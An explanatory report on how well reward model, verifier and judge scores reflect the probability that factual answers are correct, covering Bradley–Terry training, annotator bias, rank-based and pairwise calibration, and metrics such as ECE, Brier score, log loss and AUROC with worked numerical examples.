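# Calibration of reward model scores for factual question answering

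## What a reward score is and what calibration means

A reward model is a neural network that reads a question and an answer and produces one number, the reward score. Chatbot developers use these scores to train language models and to pick the best of several answers, and they intend better answers to get higher scores. Calibration is a property of probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. If reward scores had this property for factual correctness, a chatbot for students could treat the score as the chance that an answer is right. Few studies have measured this directly in education, so much of the evidence comes from mathematics, general benchmarks and automated grading.

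Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, in which a system is in a combination of states until someone observes it. A chatbot asked about the cat might instead name quantum entanglement, a link between particles, in a fluent sentence about the sealed box and the radioactive atom. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran answers of this kind through an open reward model in *RM-Bench*. The correct answer scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

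The highest of the three scores, 4.66, belongs to a wrong answer, so the student can't take it as a sign of correctness. It isn't a probability either. The logistic function, a standard way of converting any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns all three scores into roughly 0.99, which would be badly misleading for two of them. This is one example from one small 2024 model, so it is little evidence of how often newer models fail. It does show that a score can look like a strong endorsement yet carry almost no information about the fact in question, partly because of how the score is produced.

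### How an answer gets its score

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and the text so far. The software then picks one token, usually at random according to these probabilities, and adds it to the text. The same question can therefore produce a correct answer on one try and a wrong one on the next.

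A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a question as readily as answer it. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at this stage. Asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it correctly began with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. To get a usable assistant, developers must train such a model further, partly on comparisons between answers.

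An annotator compares two answers to the same question and marks which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually record only which answer was marked better, not by how much. The two answers with this label are called a preference pair. Many teams now have a language model do the marking because human comparisons are expensive.

The mark is a relative judgment. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that sometimes both answers are wrong. Annotators also respond to tone, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking and Blunsom, 2023) tested this by generating answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Assertive wording skewed how many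 factual errors annotators perceived, and overall preference scores under-represented factuality.

Developers build a reward model by adding a small layer to a language model that converts its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. The network scores both answers in each preference pair, and training adjusts it so that the preferred answer scores higher. The usual training rule, the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training uses no target score for individual answers, and ordinary preference data doesn't record whether an answer is true.

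Developers train a verifier differently, on single answers labelled right or wrong, such as solutions to school mathematics problems that they have checked against the answer key. It learns to output a probability that the answer is correct. Some researchers call verifiers "outcome reward models", which can be confusing because verifiers and reward models can have almost the same architecture. A reward model, however, estimates how good an answer is by the standards of the people who compared answers, rather than the probability that it is correct. A verifier's output is at least on a probability scale, though it can still be too high or too low.

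Developers use these numbers in several ways, and the demands on the number differ:

- **Training.** The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future.
- **Choosing.** In best-of-N, the system generates N answers to a question and shows the one with the highest score. Only the order of the answers matters here, and if all N are wrong the student gets a wrong answer anyway.
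- **Flagging.** The system withholds an answer, or adds a warning, when the score falls below a threshold. A score now has to mean the same thing for a chemistry question as for a history question.

Showing the student a percentage would demand the most, because the number itself would have to be right.

According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), reward models that output a single number are still the default, but some developers now use other designs. DeepSeek-V4's developers replaced theirs with a language model that grades against a rubric, and Kimi K3's developers use a judge that writes a rubric and ranks candidate answers in a tournament. Agnihotri and Kapoor found no report on whether these judges' scores are calibrated.

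### Calibration, overconfidence, discrimination and base rate

A reward model with scores converted to the range from 0 to 1 is calibrated if each score matches the observed fraction of correct answers among those given that score. For example, if 50 answers have a score of 0.8 and about 40 of them are correct, the model is calibrated at that score. Calibration describes groups of answers, since any single answer is either right or wrong.

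If only 30 of those 50 answers are correct, the model is overconfident, because it gave them 0.8 and the observed share is 0.6. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of gap in eleven language models that were asked to state their confidence in their answers. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, but the models were overconfident on hard logic questions and mostly underconfident on science trivia. These figures concern the confidence a chatbot states about its own answer, which is separate from a reward score.

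Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. AUROC measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting a tie as half. It is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and 0.5 if the score ranks them no better than chance.

The base rate is the share of answers in a set that are correct. A chatbot that gets 70 of 100 quiz questions right has a base rate of 0.7 on that quiz. Its base rate will be lower on a harder quiz, where scores calibrated on the easy quiz may be too high. Agnihotri and Kapoor found this in mathematics. They had fitted their reward to labelled answers, but on problems that the answering model mostly failed, the average reward was 0.28 and the share of correct answers was only 0.17.

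Scores can be perfectly calibrated but fail to discriminate between correct and incorrect answers, or the reverse. The table gives invented scores from three models for the same ten answers, four of which are correct, so the base rate is 0.4.

| Model | Scores of the 4 correct answers | Scores of the 6 wrong answers | Mean score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.89 | 0.935 | 1.00 |
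| B | 0.40 for each | 0.40 for each | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.80 for each | 0.80 once, 0 five times | 0.40 | 0.92 |

Model A ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but it is very overconfident, with a mean score of 0.935 and an accuracy of 0.4. A student who trusts anything scored 0.9 or higher accepts nine answers, five of which are wrong. The ranking is still valuable to a developer who has enough labelled answers to find that the useful threshold is just below 0.95. The scores alone are not enough to find it.

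Model B is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the answers it scores 0.4 are correct, but it doesn't help the student decide which ones to believe. Agnihotri and Kapoor do not base comparisons on calibration error alone because a constant score equal to the base rate would get a perfect result. Four of Model C's five answers at 0.8 are correct and none of its answers at 0 are, so its scores are accurate and also separate good answers from bad. Its ranking is slightly worse than Model A's, but it is the only one of the three whose scores a student could use as they are to decide which answers to believe.

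### Other things called calibration

Calibration in this report means agreement between a score and the rate of correct answers. Researchers also use the word for agreement with human preference. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a judge comparing two answers should output the share of people who would prefer one of them, such as 0.8 if four in five prefer it. They trained and tested such judges on votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played a range of personas in place of human annotators. Reading the probability off one small untrained model gave a mean squared gap of 0.116 between that probability and the share of votes, and their best training method cut the gap to 0.076.

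Calibrating a judge to human preference is sensible for matters of taste, but for facts it can favor wrong answers. If 80% of annotators prefer the fluent answer about entanglement, a judge calibrated to preference should give it 0.8, even though it is wrong. The small model that Li and colleagues trained reached only 46.57% accuracy on JudgeBench, a benchmark of more objective tasks, so learning to match preferences did not make it a dependable judge of correctness.

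A third usage concerns the chatbot's own confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which rewards a chatbot for answering correctly and subtracts a penalty that grows with the gap between its stated confidence and the outcome. This trains the chatbot to report its uncertainty well, but does not address the scores of a separate reward model.

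### What counts as a correct answer

Measuring calibration requires deciding which answers are correct. The rules for short factual answers are fairly settled. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) sorts answers to 1,000 questions into correct, incorrect and not attempted. It grades only the part that directly answers the question and ignores extra information unless it contradicts the reference answer. For example, if a chatbot is asked for the names of Barack Obama's children, an answer of Malia and Sasha is correct even if the chatbot adds that it is unsure. An answer that names only Malia is incorrect, and so is one that hedges and then gives a wrong name.

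Grading numerical answers requires a tolerance. The reference answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, and Haas and colleagues accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Under the original benchmark's stricter instruction, the automatic grader had marked 8,333 as incorrect. Other graders add a category for partially correct answers. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a question about the heating value of coal coke has the reference answer 24.8, and "25" counts as partially correct because it lacks the requested decimal place. Anyone checking calibration has to count that answer as correct or incorrect, or exclude it.

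Refusals affect the base rate even more. On *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Opus 4 (2025) attempted 35.5% of the questions. It answered 19.2% of all questions correctly, which is 54.1% of those it attempted. A score of 0.5 would look badly overconfident if refusals count as incorrect answers, but about right if they are excluded.

Long answers are much harder to label. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, split 170 chatbot answers into single claims and had three professional annotators check each claim against web sources. The answers contained 11.3 claims on average, and only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question. The sources were not enough to decide 29% of all claims, and 21% of the claims that the annotators could settle were wrong. The labelling problem also applies to schoolwork, but the error rate may not, because the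 questions came from misleading information on Japanese social media.

Whether a whole answer is labeled correct depends on which claims it has to get right. If one wrong claim makes an answer wrong, and each of eleven claims has an independent 21% chance of being wrong, only about 7% of answers would pass. Real errors probably cluster, which would raise that figure. If only the claims that directly answer the question count, the results are much better, since 78% of those that annotators could settle were right. So the same reward scores could look badly overconfident under the first rule but reasonable under the second.

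Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions can change, for instance when a regulator or a company acts, so a correctness label needs a date. Checking was also expensive, at about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $85 for an answer of average length. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) criticises claim-by-claim checking for treating an answer as a flat list of facts, which leaves out their order and grouping. For example, every claim in an account of the causes of a war could be correctly labelled true even though the claims are in the wrong order.

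## What the training method implies about the score

Training on preference pairs uses only score differences and annotators' choices. The level of a raw reward score is therefore arbitrary, and annotators can prefer an incorrect answer, so the score does not directly give the probability that an answer is correct.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model converts two scores into the probability that annotators prefer one answer to the other. If r(A) and r(B) are the reward scores of two answers to the same question, then

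P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. When annotators chose A, the pair contributes this loss, which training tries to make small:

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B)).

The loss is large when the rejected answer scores higher, and it shrinks towards zero as the preferred answer's score rises further above the rejected answer's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on score differences.

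According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), each pair pushes its two scores apart with a force proportional to 1 − σ(gap). This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.05 at a gap of 3, but it never reaches zero. If every pair has a single label and the network can fit them all, longer training keeps widening the gaps, and the predicted probabilities for the preferred answers approach 1. These probabilities match the actual share of annotators who prefer each answer only if similar pairs in the data carry conflicting labels, or if the developer stops training in time.

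### Why the level of a score is arbitrary

Adding the same constant c to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change the loss, because the loss depends only on the gap between two answers' scores, and (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). The constant can be different for each question. Xing (2026) proved in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that if comparisons link all the answers to a question, any two sets of scores that reproduce the preference probabilities differ only by a constant.

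The training method leaves one number per question undetermined, and a student or a warning system would need that number. The table shows invented scores for two questions.

| Question | Answer | Score r | σ(r) | P(correct answer preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 3.1 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 1 | Wrong | 1.2 | 0.77 | |
| 2 | Correct | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 2 | Wrong | −2.0 | 0.12 | |

The reward model ranks both pairs correctly and with reasonable confidence. But someone who reads σ(r) as the probability that an answer is correct would give the wrong answer to question 1 a probability of 0.77 and the correct answer to question 2 only 0.40. No threshold can therefore accept both correct answers and reject both wrong ones.

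The free constant affects discrimination as well as calibration. Across all four answers, the AUROC is 0.75, because the correct answer to question 2 scores below the wrong answer to question 1. Adding 3.5 to both scores for question 2 raises the AUROC to 1 but leaves the average loss at 0.16, so training does not favor the second set of scores over the first.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r) is the predicted probability that annotators would prefer an answer scoring r to another answer to the same question scoring zero, since r − 0 = r. The quality of a zero-scoring answer can vary between questions.

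Developers often set the zero point by convention. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, describes adding a bias so that answers written by labelers scored 0 on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting a running mean. These conventions keep the scores in a convenient range for training. But a single bias shifts every score by the same amount, so subtracting the mean of the four scores in the table would still leave the correct answer to question 2 below the wrong answer to question 1.

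### Preference and correctness

Even a perfectly fitted reward model predicts only the probability that annotators will prefer one answer to another. Their preference is a good guide to correctness when one answer contains an arithmetic mistake that everyone notices, but a poor one when annotators can't check the fact or don't take the time.

Xing models this by splitting the log-odds of choosing A over B into two parts:

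log-odds = η + β × Δ.

Δ is how much better A is, as judged by someone who has weighed all the relevant evidence. β measures how much attention the annotator gives that evidence, and η is a bias towards one answer because of its position, format or wording.

Suppose Δ is 3 in favor of "superposition" for the two answers about Schrödinger's cat (all figures here are invented). A physicist with β = 1 and no lean chooses the correct answer 95% of the time. A hurried annotator with β = 0.1 chooses it 57% of the time. If that annotator also leans towards the wrong answer because it is longer and sounds more confident (η = −1), the figure falls to 33%. A reward model that outputs 0.33 for the correct answer then fits this annotator's votes perfectly.

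Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close", where the answers are about equally good, from those that are "hard because hidden", where one answer is much better but the evidence takes a lot of work to find. Either kind can produce votes near 50–50, and the Bradley–Terry model assigns a small score gap in both cases. Factual errors in fluent prose are often of the hidden kind.

Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't solve this. Xing shows that any assumed set of true values can fit the votes exactly, given some set of annotator leans, so the votes alone aren't enough to identify the right values. Even when annotators have no lean, the number of votes needed to tell which answer is better grows as 1/β², where β is the annotators' attention. If attention falls to a tenth, about a hundred times as many votes are needed.

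Uneven attention can also cause the model to rank answers in the wrong order even when most annotators prefer the better answer in each pair. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B the second best and C the worst. About 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, because C's error is easy to spot next to B. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A because B's large margin over C outweighs its small deficit against A.

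These results depend on Xing's simplified account of how annotators choose. To support that account, Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots, and found more circular preferences than sampling noise would produce. Uneven attention would cause this pattern, but so would a mix of users with different tastes. The votes also don't show how often people chose a false answer, so the size of the problem for factual questions is unclear.

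### What a fitted conversion can recover

A reward model scores every question with the same weights, so it can't set each question's constant independently, even though the constants are free in theory. If signs of a bad answer, such as a contradiction, lower the score on most questions, then the raw score still carries information about correctness. A developer could fit a function on labelled answers to turn the score into a probability.

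Agnihotri and Kapoor provide evidence for this from Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. They used it to score single answers that other language models had written to problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following. When passed through σ, the scores averaged 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct. The scores therefore overstated accuracy by 43 percentage points on average, yet their AUROC was 0.708. It would have been close to 0.5 if the constants had outweighed everything else.

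A conversion fitted on 100 labelled answers turned the scores into probabilities. The mean squared difference between these probabilities and the outcomes was 0.217, roughly an eighth lower than the 0.249 or so that would result from giving every answer the base rate of 0.47. Some information can therefore be recovered from the scores, though on these answers it wasn't much.

The difference between two answers' scores is easier to convert into a probability than a single score is, because the constant in both scores cancels out. *WildReward* (2026) reports that this difference is a good measure of confidence after Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve. This confidence is about which of the two answers a benchmark marks as better, so it can be high even when both are wrong.

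For single answers, the conversion gives equal scores equal probabilities whatever the question. In the example with two questions, any curve that rises with the score gives the wrong answer to question 1, which scores 1.2, a higher probability than the correct answer to question 2, which scores −0.4. The fit can only average over the per-question constants in the labelled set. If students ask different kinds of questions, both the constants and the base rate may change.

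### Training objectives that aim at a probability

Developers can avoid the conversion problem by training on a different target. The table compares the main options. A probability always refers to some population of answers, and for a student the relevant population is the chatbot's answers to students' questions.

| Model | Labels | What the number estimates | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | Which of two answers is better | Through score gaps, the share of annotators who prefer one answer | Pairs that annotators compared |
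| Verifier | Right or wrong, for each answer | The chance that the answer would get the label "right" | Sampled answers, in the proportions used for training |
| Ordinal reward model | Which of two answers is better, sometimes with quality grades | How likely each quality rating is | Answers in the preference data |
| Judge fine-tuned on right and wrong labels | Right or wrong, for each answer | The same as a verifier | The same as for a verifier |
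| Judge that developers only prompt | None | How likely the model is to write "Yes" next | None defined by labels |

**Verifiers.** The usual loss for a verifier is cross-entropy. If the verifier outputs q, the loss is −log q for a correct answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Consider a group of answers that the verifier can't tell apart, of which a share p is correct. The average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

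and it is smallest when q = p. The best the verifier can do is therefore to output the true share. Squared error has the same property. In contrast to the Bradley–Terry loss, adding a constant to the verifier's internal score changes q and makes the loss worse, so training does fix the level.

In an early example, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions per problem from a single language model, labelled each one by its final answer, and trained a verifier on the labels. They used squared error and found that cross-entropy made a negligible difference. The verifier's score estimates how often similar solutions from that model, on similar school mathematics problems, reach the right final answer. Some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and still count as correct, which matters if a student is meant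 to learn from the explanation.

The score also depends on the proportion of correct answers in the training data. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) always used equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions for training. A verifier trained this way estimates the probability that an answer is correct when half of all answers are. A score of 0.8 therefore means odds of 4 to 1. For a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 9, which gives a probability of 0.97. For one that is right 20% of the time, it divides them by 4, which gives 0.50. This correction assumes that the chatbot's right answers resemble the right answers in training, and that its wrong answers resemble the wrong ones.

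Training with a loss designed to produce probabilities doesn't guarantee that those probabilities are well calibrated. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. A wrong solution ignores the word "each" and gives a total of $8 instead of $16. Their ordinary verifier scored this solution 0.999, a score at which a well-calibrated verifier would be wrong only once in a thousand times. They chose the example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

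**Scores from token probabilities.** Zhang and colleagues also trained a language model to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. Next-token training uses cross-entropy, so it pushes this score toward the same probability as the ordinary verifier's, again for a population in which half the solutions are correct. A second version writes out its checking before it answers. They ran this version 32 times per solution and averaged the probability of "Yes". The average for the wrong streaming solution was 0.0015.

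Many developers skip the fine-tuning and prompt a general language model to judge. The probability of "Yes" then depends on everything the model has learned about text, and it has not been fitted to a labelled set of answers. A conversion fitted on labelled answers can correct the probability, but it may not work in other domains. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a conversion for a prompted judge on mathematics answers and then applied it in four other domains. The average gap between probability and accuracy grew in all four, rising from 0.20 to 0.30 for instruction following. They also built a judge from the same language model with an output layer trained for making decisions. For that judge, the conversion fitted on mathematics reduced the gap in all four domains. The way a judge produces its probability therefore affects how well a correction transfers, although the evidence is a comparison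 of two judges by the developers of one of them.

Some judge models, trained on preference labels, write a critique before choosing between two answers. The critique can make the verdict look like a fact check. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge called both factually correct and chose the first for its better structure. The human annotator also chose the first, but because the second was historically inaccurate. Training that rewards only the verdict would reinforce the judge's choice even though it missed the error.

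Wang and colleagues compared judges' critiques with human ones to measure how often a correct verdict came with a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small open judge. In mathematics, by contrast, right answers almost never came with invalid reasoning. A judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing, but it is much harder to guess the answer to an open-ended mathematics problem. The judges' rates may be somewhat too high, since another language model decided whether a critique was flawed based on its overlap with the human critique, and a judge can have a valid reason that the human didn't mention.

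**Ordinal and distributional reward models** output a probability for each of several quality ratings instead of a single score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) defines the probability that annotators prefer answer A to answer B as the probability that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. Suppose A gets ratings of 3, 2 and 1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and B gets them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A's rating is then higher with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. B's is higher with probability 0.16, and they tie with probability 0.29.

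A spread-out distribution can express doubt, and one with two peaks can represent annotators who disagree. The scale is also bounded, so scores can't drift without limit. Preference pairs still don't determine which rating counts as good enough. The developers address this with a second training method, which uses answers labelled good, normal or bad and pushes each answer's probability into the matching part of the scale. This anchors the level of a single score, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't do. However, the labels grade overall quality, so the probability of a top rating can be read as a probability of correctness only to the extent that the people who labelled the answers checked the facts.

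### Calibration as a rank among answers

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibrated" in a different sense. It calls a reward calibrated if the reward equals the answer's rank among answers to the same question. The rank is the share of answers sampled from the chatbot that the given answer outscores, with ties counting as half. An answer that beats 90 of 100 samples and loses to the rest gets 0.9.

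This removes the free constant, because adding c(question) to all of a question's scores doesn't change their order. Other order-preserving transformations have no effect either. If the two answers to each question in the earlier example are equally likely, both correct answers get 0.75 and both wrong ones get 0.25 (each answer ties with itself), so the misplaced levels no longer matter.

But the rank also discards information about how good the answers are as a group. Balashankar and colleagues prove that, if no two answers tie, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every question, so they average 0.5. If a chatbot always gets an easy question right and always gets a hard one wrong, the ranks have the same spread on both questions, and the best of 100 wrong answers to the hard one still gets a rank close to 1.

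Balashankar and colleagues tested a reward model trained on preferences for helpful dialogue. For each of 10 random prompts, they generated 100 responses and plotted each response's score against its rank. If the model were calibrated in their sense, all the points would fall on a diagonal line. On most prompts the points deviated significantly from that line, by amounts that varied with the prompt. They conclude that reward models are typically miscalibrated, a broad claim to rest on one model and 10 prompts. According to the error bound in their paper, ranks estimated from 100 samples could also be off by up to about 0.14.

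The variation between prompts fits the shift argument, since nothing in training makes scores comparable across questions. It isn't evidence about factual correctness, because even a perfect verifier would fail the same test. If 70 of 100 answers were right, it would score 70 of them near 1 and 30 near 0, far from a diagonal. The definition suits its original purpose of training a chatbot whose answers beat those of an earlier version, but a student would probably misread a score of 0.9.

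### Calibration of whole rankings and of pairs

A reward model can also produce probabilities for whole rankings. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry by picking the best answer with probability proportional to e^r, then the next best from those that remain, and so on. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, ICML 2026) works out how calibration at these different levels is related.

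Full-rank calibration is the strictest condition that Thies and colleagues define. Among all questions for which a model predicts the same probabilities for every possible order of the answers, each order must occur as often as predicted. Pairwise calibration applies the same requirement to each pair of answers. Thies and colleagues prove that full-rank calibration implies pairwise calibration. The probability that A beats B is the sum of the probabilities of all orders with A ahead of B, so if every order has the right probability, the sum is right too.

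Correct probabilities for pairs don't guarantee correct probabilities for full orders, because errors in the orders' probabilities can cancel when they are summed. In one counterexample, three answers A, B and C are equally good, so each of the six possible orders occurs a sixth of the time. The model gives a third to the order A, B, C, a third to its exact reverse, and a twelfth to each of the other four. The probability for every pair is still one half, which is correct. But the model gives B a 0.17 chance of coming first and A and C 0.42 each, when the true figure for all three is 0.33. A developer who checked only pairs would miss these errors, even though they affect the probabilities that matter in best-of-N, those for which answer is best.

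A looser version of the full-rank condition also hides errors, because it groups together all cases in which one particular order has the same predicted probability, whatever the model predicts for the other orders. In an example from Thies and colleagues, a forecaster gives rain a 0.3 chance in two kinds of weather, and it rains on 20% of days in one and 40% in the other. The forecast is right on average but wrong for both kinds of weather. The same could happen with a verifier that gives 0.8 to both history and chemistry answers, if 90% of the history answers and 70% of the chemistry answers are correct.

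Thies and colleagues also measured public reward models on a standard benchmark, where better calibration was mostly associated with higher accuracy. But all of these conditions concern the order of answers. In the Plackett–Luce model, as in Bradley–Terry, adding a constant to every score for a question leaves the probabilities unchanged. A reward model could therefore meet the strictest condition on four answers about the causes of a war even if all four were wrong.

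## How calibration is measured and corrected

To check the calibration of single answers, a developer needs a score between 0 and 1 for each answer and a label marking it right or wrong. Suppose a reward model rates 100 quiz answers, and its scores take only three values after passing through σ.

| Score | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Score minus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
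| 0.7 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mean 0.76 | 100 | 54 | 0.54 | 0.22 |

### The reliability diagram and ECE

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers against the score. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here they are at (0.9, 0.6), (0.7, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.2), all below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident at all three scores.

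Scores rarely repeat exactly, so developers sort answers into bins, such as ten intervals of width 0.1, and plot each bin's mean score against its share of correct answers. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) traces this method to a 1920 table that listed how often it rained for each range of forecast chances of rain.

The diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents (Guo, Pleiss et al., *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2017). In the example, the point at 0.9 represents four times as many answers as the point at 0.3. Adding a histogram of the scores below the diagram shows these counts.

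Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in bin b − mean score in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. For the example, this is 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.22.

Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence, the mean score minus the share of correct answers, because ECE doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. In the example, overconfidence is 0.76 − 0.54 = 0.22. It equals the ECE only because all three groups are overconfident. If some groups' scores are too high and others' are too low, overconfidence can be zero even when the ECE is large.

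Some developers also report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.30 here. This measure is useful if the worst bin is the one students rely on most, but a bin with only a few answers can have a large gap by chance.

### Brier score, log loss and AUROC

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, where the outcome y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

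Brier score = (1/N) Σ (s − y)².

A wrong answer scored 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum of squared errors, and a correct one adds 0.01. Over all 100 answers the sum is 28.6, so the scores, read as probabilities, have a Brier score of 0.286. If the developer ignored the reward model and gave every answer the base rate of 0.54, the Brier score would be 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.248, which is better because it is lower.

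The scores still contain information. If the developer replaces 0.9 and 0.7 with 0.6, and 0.3 with 0.2, the Brier score falls to 0.228, which is lower than the constant prediction's.

Murphy's decomposition of 1973, which *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) sets out term by term, explains these numbers:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + outcome variance.

- Reliability is the weighted mean of (score − share correct)², so lower is better. Here it is 0.60 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.058.
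- Resolution is the weighted mean of (share correct − base rate)², so higher is better. Here it is 0.85 × 0.06² + 0.15 × 0.34² = 0.020.
- Outcome variance is base rate × (1 − base rate) = 0.248. It depends only on the answers and not on the scores.

The total is the reliability term minus the resolution plus the outcome variance, or 0.058 − 0.020 + 0.248 = 0.286. Replacing the scores with 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 reduces the reliability term to zero and leaves the resolution unchanged, so the total falls to 0.228. For the constant, both terms are zero, so the total equals the outcome variance, 0.248.

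When every answer has a different score, each answer is its own group. Resolution then equals the outcome variance and reliability equals the whole Brier score, so splitting the Brier score this way is useless. Binning the scores makes the split useful again, but *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that the split is exact only for the binned scores, since binning discards the differences within each bin.

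The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. According to scikit-learn's user guide *Probability calibration*, a worse calibrated model can have a lower Brier score if it discriminates much better. For example, suppose a model gives 0.7 to all 54 correct answers and 0.3 to all 46 wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.09 and its ECE is 0.30. Giving every answer 0.54 instead would worsen the Brier score to 0.248 but reduce the ECE to zero.

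*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that Brier scores from different question sets aren't comparable. On an easy quiz where 95% of answers are right, always predicting 0.95 gets a Brier score of 0.048 without any information about which answers are wrong. A developer should therefore compare each Brier score with the score from always predicting the base rate on the same questions.

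Log loss is the cross-entropy that developers use to train verifiers, averaged over the answers:

log loss = −(1/N) Σ [y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)].

The log loss is 0.843 for the original scores, 0.690 for the constant and 0.647 for the replaced scores, so it ranks the three in the same order as the Brier score. But it penalizes confident errors more heavily. A wrong answer scored 0.999 adds 0.998 to the Brier sum and 6.9 to the log loss sum, and a wrong answer scored exactly 1 makes the log loss infinite. This is reasonable if the labels are reliable, but labels for factual answers often contain mistakes. When some labels are wrong, a few answers can dominate the result. Lane (2025) describes this risk in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*.

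AUROC compares every correct answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs.

The example has 54 × 46 = 2,484 such pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 972 of them and ties in 1,050, so the AUROC is (972 + 525) / 2,484 = 0.603. AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so replacing 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 with 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 would not change it.

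| Scores | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 (original) | 0.22 | 0.286 | 0.843 | 0.603 |
| 0.54 for every answer | 0 | 0.248 | 0.690 | 0.500 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 (replaced) | 0 | 0.228 | 0.647 | 0.603 |

### Why ECE is not a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model reports q. The expected Brier score is

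p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Log loss is also strictly proper. In Roitman's example with p = 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.210, and reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 gives 0.250. The expected log loss is 0.611 for 0.7, 0.764 for 0.9 and 0.693 for 0.5, so log loss penalises exaggeration more than hedging by the same amount.

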